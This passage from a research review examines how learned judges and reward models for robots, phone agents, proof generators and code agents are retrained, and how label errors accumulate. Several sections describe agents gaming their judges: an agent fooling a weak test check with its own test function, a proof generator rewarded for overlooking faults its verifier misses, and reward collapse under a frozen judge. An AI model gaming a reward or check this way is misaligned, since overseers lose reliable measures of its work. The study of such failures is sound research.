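*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tests robot policies around the clock. A person collects and labels about 1,000 images per scene, and the researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on them to recognise success. If its accuracy does not exceed 95%, they run it on new images, correct the labels on those it gets wrong, and retrain it with them. The new labels therefore do not depend on the detector's own verdict. This addresses both unfamiliar images and wrong labels, but only for mistakes that a person has noticed.

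Zhou and colleagues found that the detectors were still 96% accurate after two months and roughly 200 hours of operation. However, the detectors were used only for evaluation. No agent was training against them, so nothing pushed the robots towards images that the detectors misjudged.

High average accuracy did not guarantee a good estimate for every policy. On a cloth-folding task, the automatic system counted 12 successes in 50 attempts for one policy, while human evaluation found 3. For the other five policies, the two counts differed by at most two. The outlier could have come from wrong verdicts or from failures to reset the cloth between attempts. If wrong verdicts were the cause, using this detector as a reward would have reinforced the failures it counted as successes.

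The simplest alternative is to fit a detector once and not retrain it. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained an arm on insertion and assembly tasks with a learned classifier that gives a reward of 1 when its probability exceeds 0.85. In their training equations, the classifier appears only as the source of the reward. Their improvements come from better motion control and from letting operators guide the arm by hand, so the experiments do not test the classifier. Freezing a detector is reasonable where the lighting and parts stay the same, but the candy-pushing run shows how quickly a frozen detector can fail when they change. The drawer task shows that an agent can exploit a frozen detector even in an unchanged scene.

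### The comparison that EvoHIL lacks

A small change to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would test confirmation bias on a robot directly. The robot, operator and lighting changes would stay the same, and training runs would differ only in how they label a frame when the detector fires and nobody confirms success. One set of runs would store the frame as a failure, as EvoHIL does, a second would store it as a success, and a third would leave it out. If the second set did worse than the third, the detector's own positive labels would be the cause. Comparing the first set with the third would show whether the provisional negative labels help or harm.

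Each version would need several runs, and someone would have to inspect a random sample of frames afterwards, because measuring agreement with the confirmations would automatically favour the first set. The researchers could then correct every label from the second set and retrain the detector on the same frames. If this fixed the detector, the wrong labels had caused the damage, but if it still accepted the plug on the rim, the robot had stopped producing the frames needed to correct it.

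## Judges retrained inside software agents and mathematical provers

In the robot studies, an operator or a simulator could supply true labels. Developers of agents that operate phone apps or write mathematical proofs have no such source for most new tasks, and several have used learned judges to label the new training data. These developers wrote the available reports and mainly measured the final agent's performance.

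A phone agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and responds with taps, swipes or typed text. Such tasks often leave traces that a script can check, such as a changed form field. But Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that these checks may be incomplete or possible to game. A learned judge also avoids the work of writing a check for each new instruction.

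### One verdict spread over five steps

*UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one reward model both to score the agent's actions and to judge whether it completed the task. At each step, the agent proposes ten actions, the reward model scores them, and a script keeps the five partial trajectories with the highest total scores. When a trajectory ends, the model judges success by scoring "task complete" as another action. If the model judges the task successful, the script labels every step "correct" for retraining the reward model and adds the whole trajectory to the agent's training data.

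Suppose the instruction is to set an alarm for 7:00 on weekdays. The table shows two invented trajectories, both of which the judge accepts.

| Step | Trajectory with a needless step | Trajectory with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the clock app | Opens the clock app |
| 2 | Scrolls through old alarms | Taps "add alarm" |
| 3 | Adds an alarm for 7:00 | Sets the time to 7:00 |
| 4 | Sets it to repeat Monday to Friday | Sets it to repeat every day |
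| 5 | Declares the task complete | Declares the task complete |

The first trajectory succeeds, so the verdict on the outcome is right. But step 2 is labeled "correct" even though the reward model is supposed to judge whether an action advances the task, and the scrolling did not. The second trajectory is a lookalike failure, because its last screen shows an active alarm at 7:00. Its first three labels are right and its last two are wrong. The label for step 5 repeats the judge's verdict on the outcome, so retraining makes the judge more confident that this screen shows a success.

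The needless scrolling step affects later searches. If the judge gives each useful action 0.9 and the scrolling 0.3, the first trajectory totals 3.9, compared with 4.5 for five useful steps. If retraining raises the score for scrolling to 0.8, the total becomes 4.4 and the search will drop such detours less often. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related problem, where adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets the agent exploit steps with mistakenly high scores.

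For failed trajectories, the script runs five continuations from each intermediate step and labels the step "correct" if any of them succeeds. This rule comes from Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematical reasoning, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. On a phone, the agent can often recover from a wrong tap, and Xiao and colleagues note that many invalid taps leave the screen unchanged. If each continuation after a useless tap succeeds with probability 0.3, the script labels the tap "correct" with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The judge's false positives have a similar effect. If no continuation can succeed but the judge accepts one failure in ten, with independent errors, the script still labels the step "correct" 41% of the time.

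A method called FreePRM also derives its step labels from whether the final answer was right, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). *FreePRM* (2025) warns that automatic step labels can be noisy and can make a model trained on them worse.

### Gains over three rounds

After three rounds, the agent's success rate on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, had risen from 18.1% to 38.7%, and the reward model's accuracy on single steps had risen from 68.2% to 79.6%. Both models gained most in the first round. AndroidLab has its own criteria for completing a task, so a more lenient reward model could not have produced the agent's gain by itself.

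Most of the reward model's training data did not depend on its own verdicts. About 458,000 examples came from existing datasets with human-annotated actions, and only 59,000, or 11%, came from exploration. The existing examples probably kept the judge stable, much as a fixed reference distribution did in the numerical model. These examples include successful trajectories that the researchers padded with extra steps after the task was complete, which should discourage needless actions after completion but not detours before it. Each round also added new tasks, including some that the agent had failed before, which helped counteract narrowing.

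Xiao and colleagues report no audit of the exploration labels, and nobody in the procedure they describe could have caught an alarm set for the wrong days. They did test the reward model's judgments of whole trajectories, and it reached an F1 score of 82.1%. But by the paper's totals, 400 of the 450 failures in this test were successful trajectories that the researchers had cut short, padded or mixed with steps from another task, and the reward model had trained on failures made in the same ways. An agent had produced only the other 50, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model detects failures that look like successes.

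The outcome verdict catches some errors that the step scores miss. In one published example, the reward model guided the agent through every step, then correctly judged that the attempt had failed. The rise in success is also too large to dismiss. But the researchers retrained both the agent and the reward model in each round, so the figures don't show how the agent would have done with the original judge.

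### A second judge that reads the first one's reasons

*MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds another model to correct the judge. A specialist judge, trained on about 73,000 automatically labelled phone actions, gives a verdict on each action the agent proposes, with a reason and, if it rejects the action, a replacement. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, receives all of this along with the instruction and the screen, and decides whether the specialist was right. The action GPT-4o chooses goes into the agent's training data, and any case in which it overrules the specialist also goes into the specialist's training data.

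In one example, the agent taps "Confirm Seat Selection" in a cinema app. The specialist accepts this as the natural next action, but GPT-4o flags that the screening date differs from the one in the instruction. The specialist then gets a correction that it could not have produced from its own verdicts.

If GPT-4o had also overlooked the date, it would have agreed with the specialist, the error would have gone uncorrected, and the agent would have trained on the wrong booking. The specialist would not have trained on it, because it trains only on disagreements. A shared error can therefore persist, but retraining does not directly make the specialist more certain of it, which is an advantage over labelling every accepted step "correct".

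The two judges can make the same mistake when the material they receive lacks the deciding fact, or when a wrong action looks reasonable. GPT-4o also reads the specialist's reason before giving its own verdict, and a plausible wrong reason may sway it. Hiding the reason from GPT-4o would avoid this, but would also withhold an explanation that is often useful. The table gives the judges' accuracy on a test made by the same procedure as the specialist's training data.

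| Judge | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 93.1% | 97.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 87.6% | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Specialist and GPT-4o | 93.6% | 96.1% | 68.0% |
| Specialist with knowledge of the apps | 97.7% | 99.3% | 96.1% |

GPT-4o makes the final decision, although it is much weaker than the specialist on moderate and hard cases. Out of 1,000 moderate cases, the specialist alone gets 973 right and the pair gets 961, so GPT-4o must have overturned at least 12 correct verdicts. During retraining, these reversals would count as corrections and enter the specialist's data with wrong labels. Such errors come from a weak check rather than from self-labelling, and comparing the two judges' verdicts cannot reveal them.

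The last row suggests that many errors on hard cases were due to missing information. There, the researchers gave the specialist structured descriptions of valid action sequences in the apps, such as having to swipe a panel before a certain button appears. Accuracy on hard cases rose by 29 points, compared with 1.3 points from adding GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also penalise false positives more than false negatives when they train the specialist. It earns 1 for a right verdict, loses 0.5 for accepting a wrong action and loses 0.2 for rejecting a right one. If p is the probability that the action is right, accepting it pays more on average when

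p − 0.5(1 − p) > (1 − p) − 0.2p,

which means when p exceeds 56%. Without the different penalties the limit would be 50%, so this protection is weaker than the penalties suggest.

The system went through two rounds of 2,154 episodes each. The agent's success rate on single steps rose from 74.1% to 76.6% and then 78.6%, and the specialist's rose from 73.6% to 76.5% and then 78.3%. The agent's initial 74.1% equals the rate, reported elsewhere in the paper, at which its actions exactly matched the annotated ones, so the measure appears to be independent of both judges. On apps absent from training, the agent improved from 75.0% to 78.9%, which is evidence against serious narrowing over these two rounds. These single-step rates do not measure how often the agent completes a whole task.

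### Proofs in which no analysis finds a fault

A judge has to assess a proof's argument, because a proof has no final screen to inspect and invalid reasoning can still reach a correct answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model called the verifier as the judge. The verifier reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fatally flawed. This score is the reward for a second model, the generator, which writes the proofs.

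Experts scored the first proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the fault. To prevent this, the researchers had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a model to check whether the reported faults were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 according to the checking model, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

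As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers automated the labelling of new proofs as follows.

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
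4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In all other cases, the script discards the proof or sends it to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks "confirmed that the automated labels aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't give an agreement rate or values for n, m or k.

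Suppose each analysis has an independent chance q of finding a particular fault, and the checks confirm every real fault. The chance that all n analyses miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of finding the fault in one analysis | Missed by 8 | Missed by 32 | Missed by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 43% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% |

This explains how the verifier can learn from its own labels. In a majority vote, a fault would affect the label only if more than half of the analyses found it. With k = 1, one confirmed objection overrides 63 approvals. With 64 analyses, the procedure catches a fault more often than not if q is above about 1.1%. Retraining then rewards the verifier for reporting the fault, so q should rise. Below that threshold, most proofs with the fault are labeled 1. An analysis that finds the fault in one of these proofs and scores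 it 0 gets no reward, so q should fall further.

The checks can also remove a correct objection. Suppose that q, the chance that a single analysis produces a valid objection, is 10%, and that each of three checks has a 40% chance of confirming this kind of fault. A majority then confirms it only 35% of the time, and the chance that no valid objection survives from 64 analyses rises from 0.1% to 10%. Using more checks (a larger m) would make this worse, because each check is more likely to reject the objection than to confirm it.

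The n analyses are random samples from one model, so they are less independent than analyses by n different mathematicians would be. If the model has learned a false lemma, for example, q may be zero for every proof that uses it, in which case more samples will not help. Averaging q across proofs hides this problem. Suppose that 95 of 100 flawed proofs contain faults with q = 0.3 and five contain faults with q = 0. The average q is 0.285, and at that value the formula predicts practically no misses with 64 analyses. But the five proofs with q = 0 all pass and enter the training set as correct.

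The checks are not independent of the generator either, because Shao and colleagues trained the verifier to write proofs as well as check them. The generator starts each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. The model that writes a proof with the false lemma is therefore closely related to the one that has to find the error.

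The generator can also learn the verifier's blind spot through its reward. It assesses its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a reward for an accurate, well-founded self-assessment. If the verifier finds a fatal fault, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for denying it. If the verifier misses the fault, the generator earns 0.76 for admitting it and up to 1 for claiming that the proof is perfect, so training rewards it for overlooking the same fault.

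Step 5 may narrow the verifier's training data. Once the procedure had replaced human labelling, the script presumably discarded every proof with too few valid objections. The verifier finds a fault in these proofs only occasionally, and it would probably learn most from them.

Some of the evidence for the final system consists of the verifier's own scores, which were used to compare it with other companies' models on 91 problems and to test repeated revision. The experts' scores are stronger evidence. They graded the proofs that the verifier rated highest after a search that started with 64 proofs per problem and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the Chinese olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A search this large gives the verifier many chances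 to overrate a flawed proof, so if flawed proofs could easily get high scores, the experts should have found many of them.

Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and for the others the generator typically identified the real faults. This is good evidence against gross errors on competition problems, but the sample is small. Even if experts found no fault in 20 proofs that passed, up to 14% of all passing proofs could still be flawed, at the 95% confidence level.

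### Labels from answer checks

When a problem has a reference answer, the judge can retrain without labelling anything itself. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present one such method, PRIME, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. For each batch, the agent writes four answers per problem. A script labels each mathematical answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and labels each program with the share of tests it passes. The reward model trains on these labels, and the agent then trains on both the labels and the reward model's scores.

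PRIME also turns one label for the whole answer into rewards for its parts. The reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for each token is

reward = β × log(probability under the reward model ÷ probability under a fixed reference model).

The rewards for all tokens add up to the answer's score, and training fits only this total to the label. If a needless remark appears equally often in right and wrong answers, raising its reward would raise the scores of both and do little to improve the fit. UI-Genie's rule, by contrast, would give the remark a positive label in every success. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this way of scoring steps, found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further.

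After 240 training steps, the agent averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an agent trained only on the outcome labels. Cui and colleagues consider the continual updates to the reward model essential to this result. Their script also drops problems the agent solves too often or too rarely, which keeps both right and wrong answers in the reward model's data. A faulty derivation still gets a label of 1 if it happens to reach the reference answer.

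*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a retrained judge with a fixed one. Its outside source of verdicts is a script that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. On a test set, 96% of the answers the script accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers because it could not parse unusual formats. Of the answers it rejected, 28% were right. If the judge had trained on all the script's verdicts, its training data would have included many right answers labelled as wrong.

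Hong and colleagues therefore use the script mainly to find positive examples. For each problem, they pick one rollout that the script accepts, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The script confirms that the rewritten version no longer matches. They then train the judge to score the original above the rewrite. The table gives the agents' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

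| Agent | Before training | Script as reward | Fixed judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.9% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

(The paper reports 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed judge, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.) With the fixed judge, the reward jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120 and accuracy collapsed, while with the retrained judge the reward stayed near 0.5. Retraining the judge on outside labels therefore prevented the exploitation that occurred when it was frozen, whereas freezing the labels in the voting experiments had improved stability. The two setups differ in the source of the new labels, since the voting agents supplied their own and the script produced labels that did not depend on the judge's opinion.

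The retrained judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout retraining. The fixed judge had scored 89.4% on the same test, so the test could not show whether an agent would exploit a given judge.

The reason the updates worked is less clear. The negative examples are rewritten correct answers, not the agent's own failures, so the judge may never have trained on the outputs that fooled the fixed judge. Training on the pairs may have made it rely more on the final answer, or its weights may have changed too quickly for the agent to exploit any one flaw. The gain over using the script alone was only half a point for each agent, so these experiments support using outside labels more strongly than they support using a learned judge.

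### How much a rising success rate can rule out

UI-Genie and MagicGUI-RMS improved from round to round on tests that apparently did not use their own judges' verdicts. If wrong labels had outweighed useful ones, their agents should have got worse, as the voting agents eventually did. This is evidence against confirmation bias severe enough to prevent improvement within two or three rounds. However, both phone agents learned largely by imitating selected actions, which probably exploits a judge's flaws less than hundreds of updates towards a higher score would.

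A judge can still become much worse at recognising failures while the agent improves. Take UI-Genie's success rates and suppose that the judge accepts every success, along with 10% of failures at the start and 25% after three rounds. (Both percentages are invented.)

| | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes, per 1,000 attempts | 181 | 387 |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 82 | 153 |
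| Share of accepted attempts that failed | 31% | 28% |

The success rate has doubled, and the training labels for "success" have become slightly cleaner, even though the judge now accepts failures at two and a half times the earlier rate. The labels are cleaner because the improved agent produces fewer failures to misjudge. An inspector who sampled only accepted attempts would therefore see a small improvement. To find the deterioration, the inspector would have to compare the judge's verdicts with true labels on failures.

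## Experiments on where to spend correct labels

In the phone-agent studies, the judge, the agent and the tasks all changed from round to round, so nobody could isolate the effect of wrong labels. A more direct test changes only the labels.

### Removing only the wrong majority votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ran such a test on voting agents. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the DAPO mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The runs differed in their labels:

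- the reference answer for every problem;
- the majority-vote label for every problem;
- the majority-vote label only where it matched the reference answer, with a weight of zero for all other problems.

With majority-vote labels, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The share of correct labels had already been shrinking before the fall. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training. The same pattern appeared with another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, and on logic puzzles.

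Masking removes whole problems, mostly hard ones, and voting is more stable on easy problems anyway. But the run with reference answers kept the hard problems and avoided this collapse, so the hard problems seem to have done damage only when their labels were wrong. Narrower data doesn't explain the collapse either, because the masked run had the narrowest data of the three and remained stable.

Instability may also have causes other than wrong labels. In a related test on Phi-4-mini-instruct, the researchers scaled the updates from wrongly labelled problems almost to zero, and training still tended to collapse. They link the collapse to the lack of a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

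Masking is useful only as a diagnostic, because the script must have the right answers to identify the wrong votes, and a developer who had all the right answers would simply train on them.

### Which problems get a true label

With a limited budget, a developer has to choose which problems to label. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a true label by how much it would change the agent's update. Their corrective advantage gap (CAG) is

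CAG = √(sum over rollouts of (advantage under the true label − advantage under the vote)²).

In one of their examples, the question is how many games Ted lost, and the right answer is 6. Of the eight rollouts, two answer 3, two answer 4, one answers 10, one answers 6 and two give no answer. The script breaks the tie in favour of 3, so each rollout that answers 3 gets an advantage of 1.73 and every other rollout gets −0.58. Under the true label, the rollout that answers 6 would get 2.65 and every other rollout −0.38, so the CAG is 4.41.

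In the asymptote problem from the voting experiments, four of the eight rollouts gave the wrong majority answer and three were right, which gives a CAG of 5.3. The maximum for eight rollouts is 5.66, which occurs when every rollout outside the wrong majority is right, because the true label then exactly reverses the update.

The CAG is zero when the vote is right. It is also zero when all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, because GRPO then makes no update under either label. It therefore measures the harm a wrong label does to the agent's current update. A separate judge trained on that unanimous label would still learn the mistake.

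In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which wrong votes to correct. Correcting random wrong votes, those with the most scattered answers, or those with the least probable wording did not prevent collapse. Correcting those with the highest CAG largely prevented it. Every rule was applied only to wrong votes, so the difference came from which errors were corrected.

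Like masking, this comparison requires knowing the right answers in advance. CARE, which Wang and colleagues propose for practical use, predicts the CAG instead. It uses two small neural networks whose inputs include the agent's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. CARE works roughly as follows for a batch of 64 problems and a budget of 20%.

1. One network estimates the probability that each majority-vote label is right. The script keeps the 16 safest labels and scales their advantages by this probability. (For the smallest model, it keeps only a tenth of the batch.)
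2. For the remaining problems, the other network predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are right, which gives an expected CAG. The 13 problems with the highest values get true labels.
3. The script drops the other 35 problems.
4. Both networks retrain on the problems with true labels.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The columns between "Votes only" and "All true" show results with true labels for 20% of the problems.

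| Agent | Before | Votes only | Random | Most scattered | Highest CAG | CARE | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Adding true labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, presumably because the other four fifths kept their majority-vote labels. CARE also beat selection by the actual CAG, although it used only predictions. CARE's removal of doubtful labels can explain this result, but a better choice of problems can't. The other methods kept a majority-vote label on every problem without a true one, and they improved when the researchers trained them only on the truly labelled fifth. Much of CARE's advantage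 therefore probably comes from excluding wrong labels.

*GeoMin* (2026) describes related methods in which a small labelled set guides the filtering of self-labels. CARE differs by choosing new problems to label during training, but after a warm-up period, the script never requests a true label for a majority vote that the first network accepts as safe. If that network confidently accepts some kind of wrong vote, it can correct this error only through what it learns from other problems.

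### Labels on the programs that a judge selects

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested the opposite policy, which labels the cases the judge rates highest. Each of their small synthetic tasks is to reproduce a hidden program of four instructions, drawn from a set of six that includes "add 1" and "square". A candidate program's true score is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the right output. The judge predicts this score from the program's length and counts of its instructions and adjacent instruction pairs, without running the program.

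To measure how well the judge chooses among N candidates, they define

soundness at N = average true score of the judge's choice ÷ average true score of the best candidate.

With a single candidate, the judge's choice is also the best candidate, so soundness is 1. In one experiment with 2,048 candidates, the judge's choices had an average true score of 0.104, compared with 0.831 for the best candidates, so soundness was 0.13. The overall soundness score is the average over N = 1, 2, 4, ..., 2,048 candidates.

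Each judge started with 500 labels on random programs. One version then repeatedly received correct labels for the 16 programs it rated highest out of 256 new ones and retrained, while another received labels for random programs. Over 40 tasks, 150 labels on top-rated programs gave a soundness score of 0.617, compared with 0.595 for 1,500 labels on random programs.

The difference of 0.022 is small. The two curves start at 0.500 and 0.531, and if those are the scores before any extra labels, chance alone produced a larger gap. The difference is more convincing with 1,500 labels each, where the scores were 0.706 and 0.595. In a larger replication, with 80 tasks and about ten billion possible programs, 300 labels on selected programs again beat 3,000 on random ones.

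Labels on selected programs are more useful because the judge's choice depends only on the top of its ranking. Random programs have an average true score of 0.079, so most random labels only confirm that a bad program is bad. When the judge overrates a program, that program rises to the top and gets a true label, which lowers the scores of similar programs at the next retraining. Other overrated programs then replace it at the top and get labeled too. An agent that exploits a judge also tends toward cases the judge overrates.

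Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a related result for rare outputs that a judge overrates. Suppose 100 such outputs together make up 1% of what the starting model produces. By their formulas, after 7,100 labels on outputs sampled from that model, there is a 95% probability that at least 12 of the 100 remain uncorrected, and strong optimisation can then concentrate on these. About 1,540 labels are enough if the outputs are sampled from a distribution built to cover what the model might produce after optimisation. The proof assumes that each label corrects only the output it belongs to, so a judge that generalises well might need far fewer labels with either sampling method.

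The advantage of labeling selected cases did not carry over to real Python programs, where Reddy and Karmakar used one judge for many different problems. There, 240 labels on selected programs gave a score of 0.144 and 720 on random ones gave 0.170, a difference that could be due to chance. An even mix of the two did no better than selected programs alone. Reddy and Karmakar tested whether the judge was too weak or its selections covered too few cases, but found support for neither explanation. A developer whose reward model serves many tasks therefore shouldn't count on selection to reduce the number of labels needed tenfold.

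The last experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as an agent on Python problems for 400 steps. Three runs started with the same simple reward model. One run kept it frozen, and the other two retrained it every 25 steps on labels for 10% of the recent rollouts. In one of these two runs, the labels came from a language model that read the code, and in the other they came from running the tests. A fourth run used the test results directly as the reward.

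| Source of the agent's reward | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model retrained on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The two retrained versions had the same schedule and the same number of labels, so the gap of 0.109 between their true scores is evidence that label quality matters. The language model's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on even these poor labels was much better than no retraining, probably because the language model and the reward model made different mistakes. However, each result comes from a single run. The experiment also does not measure confirmation bias itself, because no run retrained the reward model on its own labels.

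### Accepting or rejecting labels by group

When there are far more machine labels than people can check, people can check a sample from each data source and accept or reject the whole source. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical proofs in *ProofVerifier*. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and a script kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. The researchers grouped the proofs by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof.

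People then checked samples from each group in three rounds, covering at least 30 proofs for most groups. The researchers discarded any group where agreement between the people and the machine labels fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. They accepted 18 of 30 groups, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took less than 100 hours. The researchers estimate that labelling the whole training set of about 20,000 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

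This procedure catches errors that affect a whole group. In one group, GPT-5-mini had rewritten reference solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. People agreed with the labels on all 14 positive examples in the sample, but on only 4 of the 13 negative ones. Overall agreement was 67%, so the researchers discarded the group. The models had been unanimous on all of these proofs, so agreement among them had not revealed the problem.

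A group can still pass when its rarer label is unreliable. In the group of GPT-5-mini's rewritten solutions from another collection, OlympiadBench, people agreed with the labels on all 21 positive examples and disagreed on the only negative one, so the group passed with 95% agreement. It contributed 1,252 proofs labelled correct and 75 labelled flawed to the training set. Even if all 75 of those labels were wrong, they would make up less than 6% of the group, within the permitted 10%.

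Small samples often miss rare errors. If a false lemma affects 2% of a group, 30 random checks have a 55% chance of missing it. Finding it once would not be enough to fail the group, because a group can pass with three errors in 30. An agent trained against the resulting judge could learn to use the lemma more often.

Discarding groups also makes the data less varied. In some groups, a model had filled gaps in a reference solution, which tends to produce subtle errors. All four such groups from OlympiadBench failed the check. In a separate test, using less varied prompting methods lowered the trained judge's accuracy from 76.8% to 69.9%, although this also removed two thirds of the data. Relabelling a rejected group by hand would preserve its variety but take more work.

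### Which rollouts to check

Suppose the plug detector has scored 1,000 new rollouts. It scores 600 of them near 1, but only 480 of those are real insertions, and the other 120 show the plug on the rim. In another 100 the gripper hides the plug, so the scores are near 0.5 and half the verdicts are wrong. The remaining 300 show the plug on the table, and the detector correctly scores them near 0. In total the detector is wrong about 170 rollouts, or 17%, and a person has time to check 50 of the 1,000.

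| Rollouts checked | Expected errors found | Plugs on the rim among them | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 25 | 0 | 50% |
| Most confidently accepted | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Random | 8.5 | 6 | 17% |

Checking the least confident verdicts finds the most errors but none of the plugs on the rim, because the detector accepts those with high confidence. Those errors also earn the agent the highest reward. Checking confidently accepted rollouts finds the most plugs on the rim, provided that the person samples from all 600 rather than checking only the highest scores. If the detector scores real insertions at 0.99 and plugs on the rim at 0.95, the 50 highest scores will all belong to real insertions.

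Direct comparisons offer little support for labelling the most uncertain problems, which *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) recommends on the ground that random annotation wastes scarce labels. The strategy is reasonable when most errors occur where the model is unsure. In the larger replication by Reddy and Karmakar, 3,000 labels gave a soundness score of 0.664 when applied to selected programs, 0.587 when applied to uncertain ones and 0.579 when applied to random ones. In the mathematics experiments by Wang and colleagues, labelling the problems with the most scattered votes worked about as well as labelling random ones. On their logic puzzles, the same method did much better than random choice for Qwen3-8B (29.8% against 10.5%) and much worse for Qwen3-4B (12.8% against 29.6%).

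Some errors among accepted rollouts also do more harm than others. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on programming problems with a weak check that the agent could fool by supplying its own test function. A stronger check could examine about a third of the rollouts that passed. When these were chosen at random, 46% to 56% of all rollouts were still fooling the weak check late in training. When the stronger check started with the problems on which the fewest rollouts had passed, this share fell close to zero within about ten steps, and the stronger check examined about half as many rollouts as with random selection.

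GRPO explains the difference. With 16 rollouts per problem, a false pass has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, but only 0.56 if it is one of twelve. The size of the penalty mattered too. In these runs, the agent received 3.5 for passing, 0.5 for an ordinary failure, and −2.5 for a false pass that the stronger check caught. False passes also became rare in a single run that used −0.25 in place of −2.5. When a caught false pass received 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, checking the problems with the fewest passes was no better than checking random ones. In these experiments, the stronger check corrected the agent's reward directly, without retraining a judge.

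Targeted checks alone cannot measure a detector's overall error rate, as the last column of the table shows. Checking only uncertain cases would give an estimate of 50%, and checking only accepted rollouts would miss every success that the detector confidently rejects. For an unbiased estimate, every rollout must have a known chance of being checked.

The person can still concentrate on accepted rollouts by dividing the 50 checks into 40 random ones among the 600 accepted rollouts and 10 among the other 400. On average, 20% of the first sample and 12.5% of the second will be errors. Weighting by the size of each part gives

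0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 17%.

This weighting is safer for measurement than for training. Li and colleagues tried a similar correction on arithmetic puzzles, scaling up each penalty in proportion to how rarely the stronger check examined a rollout. The agent finished 6 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than one trained with targeted checks, which they attribute partly to more random updates.
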